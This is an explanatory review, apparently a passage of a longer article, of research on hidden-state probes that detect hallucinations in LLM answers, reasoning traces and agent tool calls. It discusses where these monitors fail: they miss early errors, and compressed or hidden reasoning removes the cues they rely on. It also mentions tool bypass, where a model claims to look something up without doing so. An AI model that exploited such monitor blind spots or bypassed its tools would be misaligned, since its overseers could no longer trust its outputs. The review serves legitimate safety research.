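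Probes trained on short answers also work less well on long ones. Linear probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Short questions with known answers are much cheaper to label, but training on them alone is not a good substitute for training on long answers labeled with web searches.

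How useful 72% recall is to a reader depends on how often the model invents things. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B answer LongFact++ prompts and found about 42 supported and 15 unsupported entities per answer. At the rates in the table, a LoRA probe would correctly flag 11 of the 15 unsupported entities and wrongly flag 4 of the 42 supported ones. If a better model made only two errors in the same length of text, the probe would catch one or two of them and raise about four false alarms.

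These scores also assume that someone has already marked where the entities are. The test takes the highest token score within each labelled span and ignores the tokens in between, while a detector in use has to identify the relevant tokens. Prasad and colleagues measured their probes under both conditions. On a validation set with the spans supplied, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. During generation, a second probe had to find the spans, and the model had been trained further. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the alarms were correct, but the system caught only 56% of the hallucinations. These percentages are not directly comparable with the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. If unsupported and supported entities occurred in the proportions above, the false positive rate would be between 3% and 4%, which is stricter than the 10% in the table.

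Asking the model about its own text works less well than reading its hidden states. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences back to the model that had written them and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short answers but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long ones, and training the model to answer this question helped little. A model without outside evidence is therefore a weak judge of its own long answers. The probe is faster and cheaper than a strong judge with web search, but the experiments cannot show that it is more accurate, because that judge produced the labels the probe was trained to reproduce.

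### Stopping the answer or correcting it

Obeso and colleagues tried the simplest use of the alarm on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models mostly get wrong. The software watched the score of every token, and as soon as one exceeded a threshold it stopped the model and returned "I don't know". Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions without the monitor and answered 27.9% of those correctly. With a threshold of 0.5 it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of them right. Per 1,000 questions, that comes to:

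| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Stop above 0.5 | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Across all five models, the loss of correct answers ranged from 46% to 71%. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy. But correct answers were lost partly because the software gave up when the monitor raised an alarm. If it had looked up the answer instead, a false alarm would have led to an unnecessary search and left the correct answer intact.

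Prasad and colleagues chose a response between these two. When their probe flags an entity, a separate prompt lets the model keep, retract or correct it, and the software inserts the result into the answer before the model continues. They trained Gemma-3-12B to do this, using two more probes to grade its retractions and corrections. The full system, which samples 32 candidate interventions for each flagged entity and picks one with the help of those probes, reduced hallucinations by 58%.

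Direct repair accounts for only 13 of those 58 percentage points. Another 10 came from the training itself, which made the model invent less even without the monitor. The remaining 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed. After a retraction, the model made fewer errors, and also slightly fewer checkable statements (59 per answer instead of 64). An early alarm can thus prevent later errors, which a check of the finished text cannot do. Of the hallucinations the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the rest of the answer degenerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search both supplied the training labels and graded the answers, so the 58% may partly reflect its biases.

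### Why a linear probe does so well

A linear probe is a weighted sum, and it is not obvious that something as varied as fabrication should yield to one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined the hidden states of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets that supply factual and hallucinated replies ready-made. For each group they averaged the hidden states at the last token, which gives two points, μ₀ for factual and μ₁ for hallucinated replies. The mean shift is the difference between them:

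δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each reply only by how far its hidden state lies along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights, fitted to all of the roughly 4,000 numbers in the hidden state, reached 0.952. Most of that gap seems to arise because many of the numbers rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to truth, and a good set of weights discounts this shared variation. A classical method that starts from δ and corrects for estimated correlations scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

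Removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to 0.499, which is chance. This is weaker evidence that the signal depends on δ than Lee and colleagues take it to be, because once two groups have the same mean, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than give every case the same score, whatever the data. A small neural network is a better test because it can also use curved boundaries. Its detection score differed from the linear probe's by at most 0.002 in every combination of model and dataset. None of twelve more elaborate designs beat the linear probe.

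This explains why a simple probe is enough for replies that someone else wrote, but it does not carry over directly to text that the model generates. In a pilot with 817 examples on a Qwen model, the direction δ learned from ready-made replies scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly worse than guessing. The directions also differed between datasets, with an average cosine of about 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). There seems to be no single direction for fabrication that works everywhere. A linear probe works well when its training examples resemble the text it is applied to, which fits the gap that Obeso and colleagues found between short and long answers.

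More complex detectors may also do better than simple ones on generated text. The LoRA probes beat the linear ones on LongFact for every model. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) report an AUROC of 0.953 for a small neural network and 0.902 for a linear probe on LongFact answers from a Qwen model. However, their results table gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy in every row, so at least one column is probably wrong. At a false positive rate of 10%, the two detectors had almost equal recall, at 70% and 69%.

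### A score before the first word

A probe can also read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, do this with one small linear probe per layer. Each probe reads the output of one attention head, the one that best separated true from false cases in training, and returns a logit, the sum before the σ function turns it into a probability. The final score is the plain average over all m layers:

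L̄ = (1/m) Σ L(ℓ)

Averaging the layers' scores beat using the best single layer, chosen on the training data, in all 18 combinations of model and dataset where both were tested. The gain ranged from 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points on a scale of 100. Learning a separate weight for each layer added almost nothing. The layers' scores overlap heavily, and with little training data the learned weights did worse than the plain average.

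However, only one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests prediction. In the other three, the prompt already contains a finished statement and the probe classifies it as true or false, the task Azaria and Mitchell set in 2023. The AUROC on those three ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six models wrote their own answers to them after the probe had given its score, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.81, well above guessing but well below what the token-level probes achieved on short answers, though those probes were tested on different questions and models.

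An agent could use such a score to decide whether to search before it answers, with almost no extra computation. But the score applies to the answer as a whole, so for a biography with 60 checkable details it doesn't show which ones to distrust. It is also computed before the model randomly chooses tokens, so it can't distinguish between attempts when the same question leads to a right answer on one and a wrong answer on the next.

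### False relations between real things

Many errors contain no invented entity. Asked for a treatment plan for a woman with mania three days after giving birth, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that lithium is "generally considered compatible with breastfeeding". Obeso and colleagues note that this overstates the drug's safety. The error lies in what the sentence says about lithium and breastfeeding together, so there is no single name or number for the probe to flag.

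The labeller sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases. It marked "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", for example, where the Senate and the senator are real and only the connection could be false. This brings some false relations into the training data, but long phrases like this one are a minority, since nine in ten spans were no longer than 13 tokens. The published scores cover only spans that the labeller marked, so a false relation it missed does not lower the recall or the AUROC.

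The labels also don't cover errors about the contents of a supplied document or a user's request, such as the invented flight date of 19 March. A probe trained on world facts might still flag that date if the model's hidden states differ whenever it fills in a detail without evidence, but we can't tell from the LongFact results.

Reasoning errors are a third gap, since a wrong step in a calculation need not contain a checkable name or date. The probes still did well on MATH, where each solution received the score of its highest-scoring token. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Length could explain part of the result, because longer solutions have more chances to include a high-scoring token and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well on MATH as the linear probe (0.852 against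 0.845). A high score for a solution also does not show that the probe found the faulty step. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) train a detector on labels for the faulty tokens themselves, but it is a separate model that reads the finished text.

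## Following an error through a long chain of reasoning

Before a model answers or calls a tool, it may write dozens of sentences of reasoning, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. One wrong inference early on can make many later sentences wrong, even if each follows correctly from the one before. The error can also do no harm, because models sometimes correct themselves. A detector that checks only the latest sentence would let through an action based on an earlier mistake, and one that never withdraws an alarm would block an action even after the model has corrected its reasoning.

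In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes to run while a model reasons. One scores the latest sentence and the other scores all the reasoning so far.

### Two scores for every sentence

Lu and colleagues treat each sentence as one step and give it two scores. The step-level score, c_step, is the estimated probability that the sentence introduces something incorrect or unsupported. The prefix-level score, c_prefix, is the estimated probability that the reasoning up to and including that sentence depends on such an error.

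Suppose an agent has to reserve a rental car at Sydney airport for a traveller whose flight leaves Melbourne at 23:30 on 18 March and takes an hour and a half.

| | Sentence in the trace | Introduces an error? | Reasoning rests on an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flight leaves at 23:30 on 18 March. | No | No |
| 2 | It takes an hour and a half, so it lands on 18 March. | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The car should be ready when the plane lands. | No | Yes |
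| 4 | But 23:30 plus an hour and a half is 01:00, so it lands on 19 March. | No | No |

Sentence 3 is the reason for having two scores. It contains no error of its own, but an agent that booked the car at this point would reserve the wrong day.

### From tokens to one vector per sentence

The probes need one vector for every sentence, which Lu and colleagues compute using only the hidden states of that sentence's tokens. If they instead averaged the hidden states of all tokens written so far, each new sentence would move the average less than the one before. With sentences of equal length, the second makes up half of the average and the twentieth only a twentieth. Vectors late in a trace would then be nearly identical whether or not the newest sentence is wrong, a problem Lu and colleagues call saturation.

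A plain average within the sentence still has a bias. Later hidden states include information from earlier tokens, but not the other way round. What the first of five tokens contributes is present in all five hidden states, while the contribution of the last token is present in one, so the average gives it a fifth of the weight. An error at the end of a sentence, such as a wrong date, is therefore easy to miss. To counteract this, Lu and colleagues give later tokens more weight:

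z = Σ α(j) h(j), with α(j) = exp(w(j)) / Σ exp(w(k)) and w(j) = (j − 1)/(L − 1)

Here h(j) is the hidden state of token j, L is the number of tokens in the sentence, and z is the resulting vector, which is then scaled to length 1. For five tokens the weights are 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.31. The weights grow exponentially, but the last token counts only about 2.7 times as much as the first, however long the sentence is.

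Most of the benefit comes from ignoring the earlier sentences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the step-level AUROC was 0.823 with the average over the whole prefix, 0.855 with only the last token of the current sentence, and 0.878 with the exponential weights. A probe that used statistics of the token probabilities instead of hidden states scored 0.747. The choice of layer mattered less than in earlier work on single tokens. The best results came from layers 16 to 20, but even layer 2 reached 0.827.

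### Training the score for the whole prefix

The prefix probe receives the vector z and the step score for the current sentence, but not its own previous score. When it scores sentence 4, any information about an error in sentence 2 has to come from sentence 4's hidden states, into which attention carries information from earlier text.

Two terms make up the training loss. The anchor loss compares the prefix score with the prefix label A(t) at every sentence t, using the cross-entropy CE, and gives the last of the T sentences extra weight:

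L_anchor = (1/T) Σ w(t) · CE(A(t), c_prefix(t)), with w(T) = λ_final and w(t) = 1 otherwise

The synchronisation loss penalises the prefix score for staying low when the step score is high:

Δ(t) = max(0, c_step(t) − c_prefix(t))

L_sync = Σ Δ(t)² · c_step(t)²

The total is L_anchor + λ_sync · L_sync. In the rental car example, suppose the probes gave the scores below and λ_final is 5.

| Sentence | Step score | Prefix score | Prefix label | Weighted cross-entropy | Synchronisation penalty |
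|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.47 | 0 |

The anchor loss is 1.20, the mean of the fourth numerical column. Most of it comes from sentence 4, where the prefix score is still 0.50 although the model has corrected itself. The synchronisation loss is 0.20 and comes entirely from sentence 2, where the prefix score lags behind a confident step alarm. Weak alarms incur almost no penalty; with a step score of 0.3 and a prefix score of 0.1, it would be less than 0.004.

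The synchronisation loss can raise the prefix score but never lower it, even when a sentence is sound, so the detector can learn to lower the score after a correction only from the labels.

### Labels written with the answer in hand

The questions came from two existing collections, one of questions that require several facts and one of reasoning puzzles. Lu and colleagues say the dataset has more than 10,000 traces and 200,000 steps, but the counts in their table add up to 9,900 questions, of which about 8,200 gave usable traces.

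Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels. It first compared the model's final answer with the answer key, then labelled the sentences knowing whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, it had to find the turning point and mark the reasoning as hallucinated at the end. If the answer was right, the last prefix label had to be "sound". A program discarded any trace that broke this rule, along with traces in which the prefix label flipped without a cause after a long stretch. Human experts then reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time.

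As a result, the prefix label at the last sentence records only whether the answer is correct. That is useful to predict, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct answer can follow from unsupported reasoning. Such a trace either gets a clean final label here or drops out of the data.

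One of the paper's two detailed cases relies on a wrong answer key. The puzzle gives clues to the finishing order of five golfers, including that Mya came second to last. The model chose the option that says this, but the key printed in the paper says that Dan came second to last, so Lu and colleagues present the trace as a catastrophic failure. The reasoning was muddled, and the model repeatedly placed Ana third although she finished below Mya, who was fourth. But its answer was right, and with a correct key, the labelling rule would have required a clean final label for the same reasoning.

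The labels also missed the first mistake in this trace. In sentence 12 the model declared two compatible clues inconsistent, and the prefix score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52, but the labels stayed at "sound" until sentence 24. Lu and colleagues describe the jump as an early warning that came before the hallucination. But they also call sentence 12 a critical error in their commentary, so a simpler reading is that the probe reacted to an error the labeller overlooked. The published scores count that reaction as a false alarm.

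### Results on three models

The third model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, is a Llama model trained further on the output of a larger reasoning model. The last row gives the accuracy of always returning the more common verdict, assuming the test traces had the same error rate as the whole dataset.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentences per trace | 23 | 18 | 32 |
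| Sentences that introduce an error | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Traces with a wrong final answer | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Step score, AUROC | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Prefix score at all sentences, AUROC | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Prefix score at the last sentence, AUROC | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |
| Prefix score at the last sentence, accuracy | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |
| Always the more common verdict, accuracy | 73.5% | 66.6% | 51.7% |

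According to the paper's introduction, the method correctly identifies 78% of traces. On Llama, labeling every trace as hallucinated would be correct 73.5% of the time, so the probe adds less than five percentage points. The AUROC of 0.727 is a better measure of its ability, which is modest. The result for the DeepSeek model is much stronger, because the probe classified 87.5% of answers correctly when right and wrong answers were about equally common.

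On Llama and Qwen, the prefix score does worse at the last sentence than over all sentences together. One likely reason is that most prefixes are sound early in a trace but not late in it, so a probe can gain from any sign in the hidden states of how far the reasoning has got. This cue helps much less at the last sentence. Lu and colleagues' baseline, the average over the whole prefix, fits this explanation. On Llama, its AUROC fell from 0.867 over all sentences to 0.611 at the last one.

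The last sentence often also contains the answer, so a detector may be judging the answer instead of the reasoning. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested this for detectors that read only text. They either replaced the final answer in each trace with the correct one or deleted the sentences that announced it, and left the reasoning unchanged. This greatly changed how several detectors separated good traces from bad ones. Nobody has yet run this test on Lu and colleagues' probe, though it would be easy.

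### Early errors pass more often

The most important result for an agent is that the step score misses about two-thirds of early errors as the model writes them. Lu and colleagues divided the Llama traces into thirds and applied a threshold of 0.5 to the score. Recall was between 0.31 and 0.34 in the early third, which is about eight sentences long, and above 0.80 in the late third.

Errors early in the chain have the most reasoning still to come after them. Recall late in the chain is less useful than it appears, because a late alarm may flag a sentence that only repeats or extends an earlier mistake. If the agent has made a tool call between the mistake and the alarm, the alarm comes too late to prevent that call.

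The AUROC moved in the opposite direction, falling from about 0.89 in the early third to 0.82 in the late third. Both can be true because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose three early errors score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and three sound sentences score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Every error scores higher than every sound sentence, but a threshold of 0.5 catches only one of the three errors. Now suppose three late errors score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three sound sentences score 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3. The same threshold catches all three errors, but it also flags two sound sentences, one of which scores higher than an error.

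Lu and colleagues suggest that early errors are rarer than later ones and leave weaker evidence. Because errors are rare near the beginning, a probe trained on the whole trace gives low scores there. A lower threshold for early sentences would therefore catch some of the missed errors, but it would also raise more false alarms. The paper does not report recall at a fixed false positive rate, so an operator can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

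The early figures may be too favourable. Lu and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of about 0.74 throughout, and an early F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of less than 0.35. A precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.31 would give an F1 score of 0.44, so at least one of the early values must be lower than stated.

The thirds are also hard to apply to a running agent, because the length of its trace isn't known until it ends. If the agent reasons for eight sentences and then sends a payment, those sentences might behave like the opening of a long trace or like a complete short one. Lu and colleagues did not break down their results by the absolute number of sentences.

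### Slow recovery after a correction

Once the prefix score has risen, it comes down slowly. In the paper's other detailed case, the model was asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identified Descartes, then digressed to his birthplace and invented a town called "Herveyn". It returned to the question in sentence 22 and gave the right dates.

| Sentence | What the model was doing | Prefix label | Prefix score |
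|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describing Descartes | 0 | 0.22 |
| 15 | Starting on the birthplace | 1 | 0.46 |
| 16 | Confusing French and Dutch towns | 1 | 0.77 |
| 21 | Ending the digression | 1 | 0.88 |
| 22 | Returning to the dates | 0 | 0.87 |
| 25 | Reasoning about the dates | 0 | 0.81 |
| 29 | Finishing | 0 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm turned on one sentence after the digression began and stayed on, so the correct answer would have reached the user or the next tool with a warning attached. Lu and colleagues count the case as a successful recovery because the score was falling, but at that rate it would have taken about nine more sound sentences to drop below 0.5.

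They observed the same asymmetry in other traces: the prefix score can jump after one bad sentence but falls only after several good ones. The synchronisation loss may contribute, since it only pushes the score up. The hidden states may also contribute, because the invented town is still in the context after sentence 22 and the model never retracted it. A high score is reasonable for a text that contains a fabrication, even if the final answer does not depend on it.

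To measure such behaviour, Lu and colleagues defined eight additional metrics. Detection lag counts the sentences between the first error and the first alarm. Lingering time counts how many sentences the alarm lasts after a correction, and another metric records whether the score drops below 0.5 within three sentences of the correction. Their method did better on these metrics than the average over the whole prefix, but they present the results only on a scale from 0 to 100, so an operator cannot work out how many sentences a typical false alarm would last.

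### Following the layers instead of the sentences

One of the baselines was the ICR Probe of Zhang and colleagues. It also tracks change over time, but it follows each token from one layer of the model to the next, while Lu and colleagues follow a trace from sentence to sentence.

Zhang and colleagues compare the direction of each layer's update to the hidden state with the attention scores. They calculate how far the update points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, turn these values into a probability distribution, and measure its divergence from the attention distribution. This divergence is called the ICR score. A low score means the update mostly follows the context, while a high score means the feed-forward network, which applies what it learned in training, dominates the update. This is close to the difference between a travel date copied from the user's message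 and one the model made up.

The ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over all tokens and passes the result, one number per layer, to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. On question answering, it had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.84. In Lu and colleagues' test on long reasoning, its AUROC at the last sentence was much lower on Llama (0.574) and Qwen (0.559), but 0.856 on the DeepSeek model. An average over all tokens would saturate in the same way as the average of hidden states, which may explain the weak results. However, Lu and colleagues' appendix describes the ICR Probe as a measure of drift between reasoning steps, which is not what Zhang and colleagues built, so it is unclear which method they ran.

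### Finding the step that ruined the answer

Later experiments give reason for caution about treating a jump in the prefix score as the point where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, defined the failing step by experiment instead of by a labeller's judgement. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models, cut them off at many points and let the model continue from each point several times. The failing step is the one after which at most one in 16 continuations reaches the right answer.

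They then trained a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states to locate this step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the trace and always picks a point at the same relative depth, since failing steps tend to come late. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes beat it under one of two training settings, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the step's location. The labels are also noisy because they are based on few continuations.

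Another probe in the same study predicted whether the final answer would be right. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 81% of the wrong traces in which a single step had made recovery impossible, compared with 47% of those that were still recoverable at every point tested. This kind of monitor is therefore weakest on the traces where a timely alarm would help most.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. A step after which the model no longer recovers is different from the first false sentence, and the steps here were blocks of at least 400 tokens. Lu and colleagues' step probe had an AUROC above 0.8 even within each third of a trace, so it was not relying only on a step's position. Subhnil and colleagues also prove a limit on streaming detectors. If a label depends on what the model writes later, and the text so far does not determine that, no detector that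 sees only the text so far can reproduce the label every time. Labels written with knowledge of the final answer can easily depend on later text in this way.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for the first wrong step directly. Their usable detector reads the trace in both directions, so it works only after the reasoning is complete. It correctly located the first error in 92.9% of cases on one set of mathematics solutions and in 34.4% on another, where using token entropy alone located it in 46.3%. When they trained the detector on one model and tested it on another, its step-level AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.59, around or below chance.

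### Reasoning without tools

Lu and colleagues' traces contain no tool calls, so their results do not show how well either score would predict a bad tool argument or an unnecessary payment. In the Descartes trace, the model wrote that it would "look up" the philosopher's dates, although it had no way to do so, and then gave the correct ones from memory. The labels treat these sentences as sound. In an agent with a search tool, the same behaviour would be tool bypass, and a probe trained on such labels would have learned to accept it whenever the remembered fact was right.

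Lu and colleagues also did not stop, correct or restart any trace after an alarm, and they leave this to future work. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did try to use a similar signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They found that the hidden state of the first reasoning step alone predicted whether a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would end up with a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of the same step. Some of the hidden state's predictive power may reflect the difficulty of the problem. Predicting the outcome of the whole trace might help to stop an agent run early, but it does not mean that the first step contains a detectable error.

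Acting on the forecast helped little. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three percentage points, and asking it to revise only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by one point. When the 3-billion-parameter model made 12 attempts at each problem, choosing the attempt with the best probe score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. The model received no new information in these experiments. An agent that responded to an alarm by consulting a calculator or a database might do better, but that would need a separate test.

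Finally, the method needs reasoning that someone can divide into sentences and label. If a model reasons internally or in a heavily compressed form, the error may not appear in any sentence. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to reason more briefly can remove the cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy. Some commercial services withhold the reasoning or return only a summary. A summary can help someone check the answer, as Yu and colleagues note, but it cannot show what happened in the steps it leaves out. Only the provider, which has both the full trace and the hidden states, could run probes like these on such a model.

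## Scoring a tool call before it runs

A tool call is easier to inspect than a chain of reasoning because its parts have fixed places. The function name comes first, then the arguments, and a bracket marks the end. A detector can read the hidden states at these places and score the call before it runs. Healy and colleagues built such a detector in January 2026, and most of their experiments concern calculators for health, finance and shopping.

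### Five kinds of error

They count five kinds of error as hallucinations:

- The model calls a function that does not exist, such as `reserve_plane`.
- The function exists but does not suit the request, such as `cancel_booking` for a traveller who wants to fly.
- An argument lies outside the values that the function accepts, such as "soon" for a date.
- A required argument is missing.
- The model writes the result itself without calling the tool (tool bypass).

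Ordinary software can catch several of these by comparing the call with the list of functions and their formats. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of 18 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which a model must turn a request into a correct call. Llama-3.3-70B got 10.5% of its calls wrong. About half of those errors were visible in the form of the call, such as text that did not parse or a number where the function requires a word. Most of the others were well-formed calls with a plausible but wrong value.

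Coding agents allow stricter checks because a program can inspect the disk directly. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies the files and code modules a proposed command relies on and looks them up before the command runs. On 2,508 actions labelled by experts, 94% of its alarms were correct, and it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, while the best judge model took almost 18 seconds and was less accurate.

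A probe is therefore most useful for calls that pass such checks, like the `book_flight` call with the invented date of 19 March. Strictly, that call fits none of the five categories, because the tool exists, suits the request and accepts the date.

### Labels from a reference call

The training labels do cover some errors of this kind. Healy and colleagues used Glaive, a public dataset of conversations that includes the correct tool call for each request. They removed this reference call, let the model write its own, and compared the two after converting both to a common format. They labelled the model's call a hallucination if the function name or arguments differed at all from the reference. This method produces many natural errors without human labelling.

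However, this rule checks whether a call matches the reference, not whether the user's request supports it. Suppose the reference call books 21 March, although the traveller never gave a date. A model could only guess the date, but the rule would label 19 March a hallucination and accept 21 March. A model that asks for the date makes no call, so the rule would apparently count its question as an error too. The rule can also penalise a correct call that reaches the same result through a different function. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that comparing strings cannot establish whether two functions are equivalent. A detector for ungrounded parameters needs labels based on what the user said.

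### One call through the detector

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B writes the flight call with the invented date. The detector uses the hidden states of the last layer, each with 4,096 numbers.

1. It takes the hidden state at the first token of the function name, `book_flight`.
2. It averages the hidden states of all the argument tokens, from "Melbourne" to the date.
3. It takes the hidden state at the closing bracket, which can include information from the whole call.
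4. It joins the three vectors into one vector z of 12,288 numbers.
5. A small neural network turns z into a probability p.
6. If p exceeds a threshold, the software holds the call. It can then block it, ask the user, choose another tool or let the model try again.

The network has two layers:

p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

The matrix W₁ produces 512 weighted sums of the numbers in z. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the network can learn patterns that a linear probe cannot. The last step is the same as a linear probe with 512 inputs.

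The published results may not come from exactly this design, because the paper gives the network's input size for Llama as 4,096, the length of one hidden state instead of three. The choice probably matters little. Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of condensing the hidden states on Qwen7B, and accuracy ranged only from 0.739 to 0.746. A plain average over the whole sequence did best. None of these versions shows which argument is wrong.

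### Repeated sampling did better

Healy and colleagues compared their detector with two methods that run the agent three times on the same request and raise an alarm if the calls differ. The table also shows the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated calls | 587 of 2,411 | 1,036 of 2,411 | 333 of 2,000 |
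| Accuracy, hidden states | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, repeated sampling | 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, no alarms at all | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Recall, hidden states | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Recall, repeated sampling | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44–0.45 |
| Precision, hidden states | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Repeated sampling was more accurate than the hidden-state detector on all three models and raised almost no false alarms, but it takes several times as much computation. On Qwen7B, it missed more than half of the hallucinated calls. The hidden-state detector was less accurate on that model than never raising an alarm, and two out of three of its alarms there were false.

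On hallucinated calls, the hidden-state detector has higher recall than repeated sampling only on Qwen7B. The paper's claim that the detector has higher recall on every model comes from a table that compares its average recall over sound and hallucinated calls with the sampling methods' recall on hallucinated calls alone.

Both sets of figures have problems. Healy and colleagues extracted 2,411 calls per model and set aside a fifth, about 480, for testing. The detailed results cover all 2,411 calls for two of the models and 2,000 for Qwen7B, so they may include calls that the detector trained on. The sampling results for Llama are not consistent with the same set of calls. With 43% of calls hallucinated, a recall of 0.73 and no false alarms would give an accuracy of 0.885, not 0.935, though sampling would still be well ahead.

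### Attention as a graph

A detector can also use the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) treats these weights as a graph in which each token is a point and each weight is the strength of the link between two points.

For each layer, Noël averages the attention matrices into one matrix A and ignores the direction of the links by taking W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with the total link strength of each token. Its second-smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler value:

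λ₂ = min Σ W(i,j) (x(i) − x(j))²

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens. The minimum is over all ways of giving each token i a number x(i) so that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. If the tokens form two groups with no links between them, all tokens in one group can share the same positive number and all tokens in the other the same negative number. Every term in the sum is then zero, and so is λ₂. λ₂ rises as the links between the groups get stronger.

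For example, if four tokens in a row are joined by links of strength 1, w and 1, then λ₂ = 1 + w − √(1 + w²). This is 0.59 for w = 1, 0.095 for w = 0.1 and 0 when the middle link is missing. Noël hypothesizes that attention breaks up in a similar way when a model hallucinates, for instance around an invented date.

Noël's most prominent result is a recall of 98.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, using a single threshold on a related measure called smoothness. But the precision was 23.6%, so the rule flagged about 900 of 1,000 calls to catch 213 of the 217 hallucinated ones. Flagging 900 calls at random would have caught about 195. The AUROC was 0.541, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Combining several measures did much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.900 on Mistral 7B.

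### Seven models compared

Noël then joined three of the four researchers behind the hidden-state detector to test both approaches on the same data. Their paper, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They again took calls from Glaive and labelled each one by comparing it with the reference call. To make the test harder, they never split examples with the same reference call between training and testing.

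They trained three detectors for each model. The hidden-state probe reads the same three places as before, but at eight layers instead of one. The layer-wise detector receives the Fiedler value and four related measures from every layer, or 160 numbers for a 32-layer model. It combines many small decision rules, such as whether the Fiedler value at one layer is below a limit. The trajectory detector uses only summaries of how each measure changes from the first layer to the last, such as its mean and slope. An approximation cuts the time to compute the graph measures from 3.3 seconds to 19 milliseconds per call.

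| Model (billions of parameters) | Hidden-state probe | Layer-wise detector | Trajectory detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1) | **0.922** | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 (2) | **0.967** | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 0.947 | **0.957** | 0.896 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3) | **0.948** | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8) | **0.969** | 0.924 | 0.432 |
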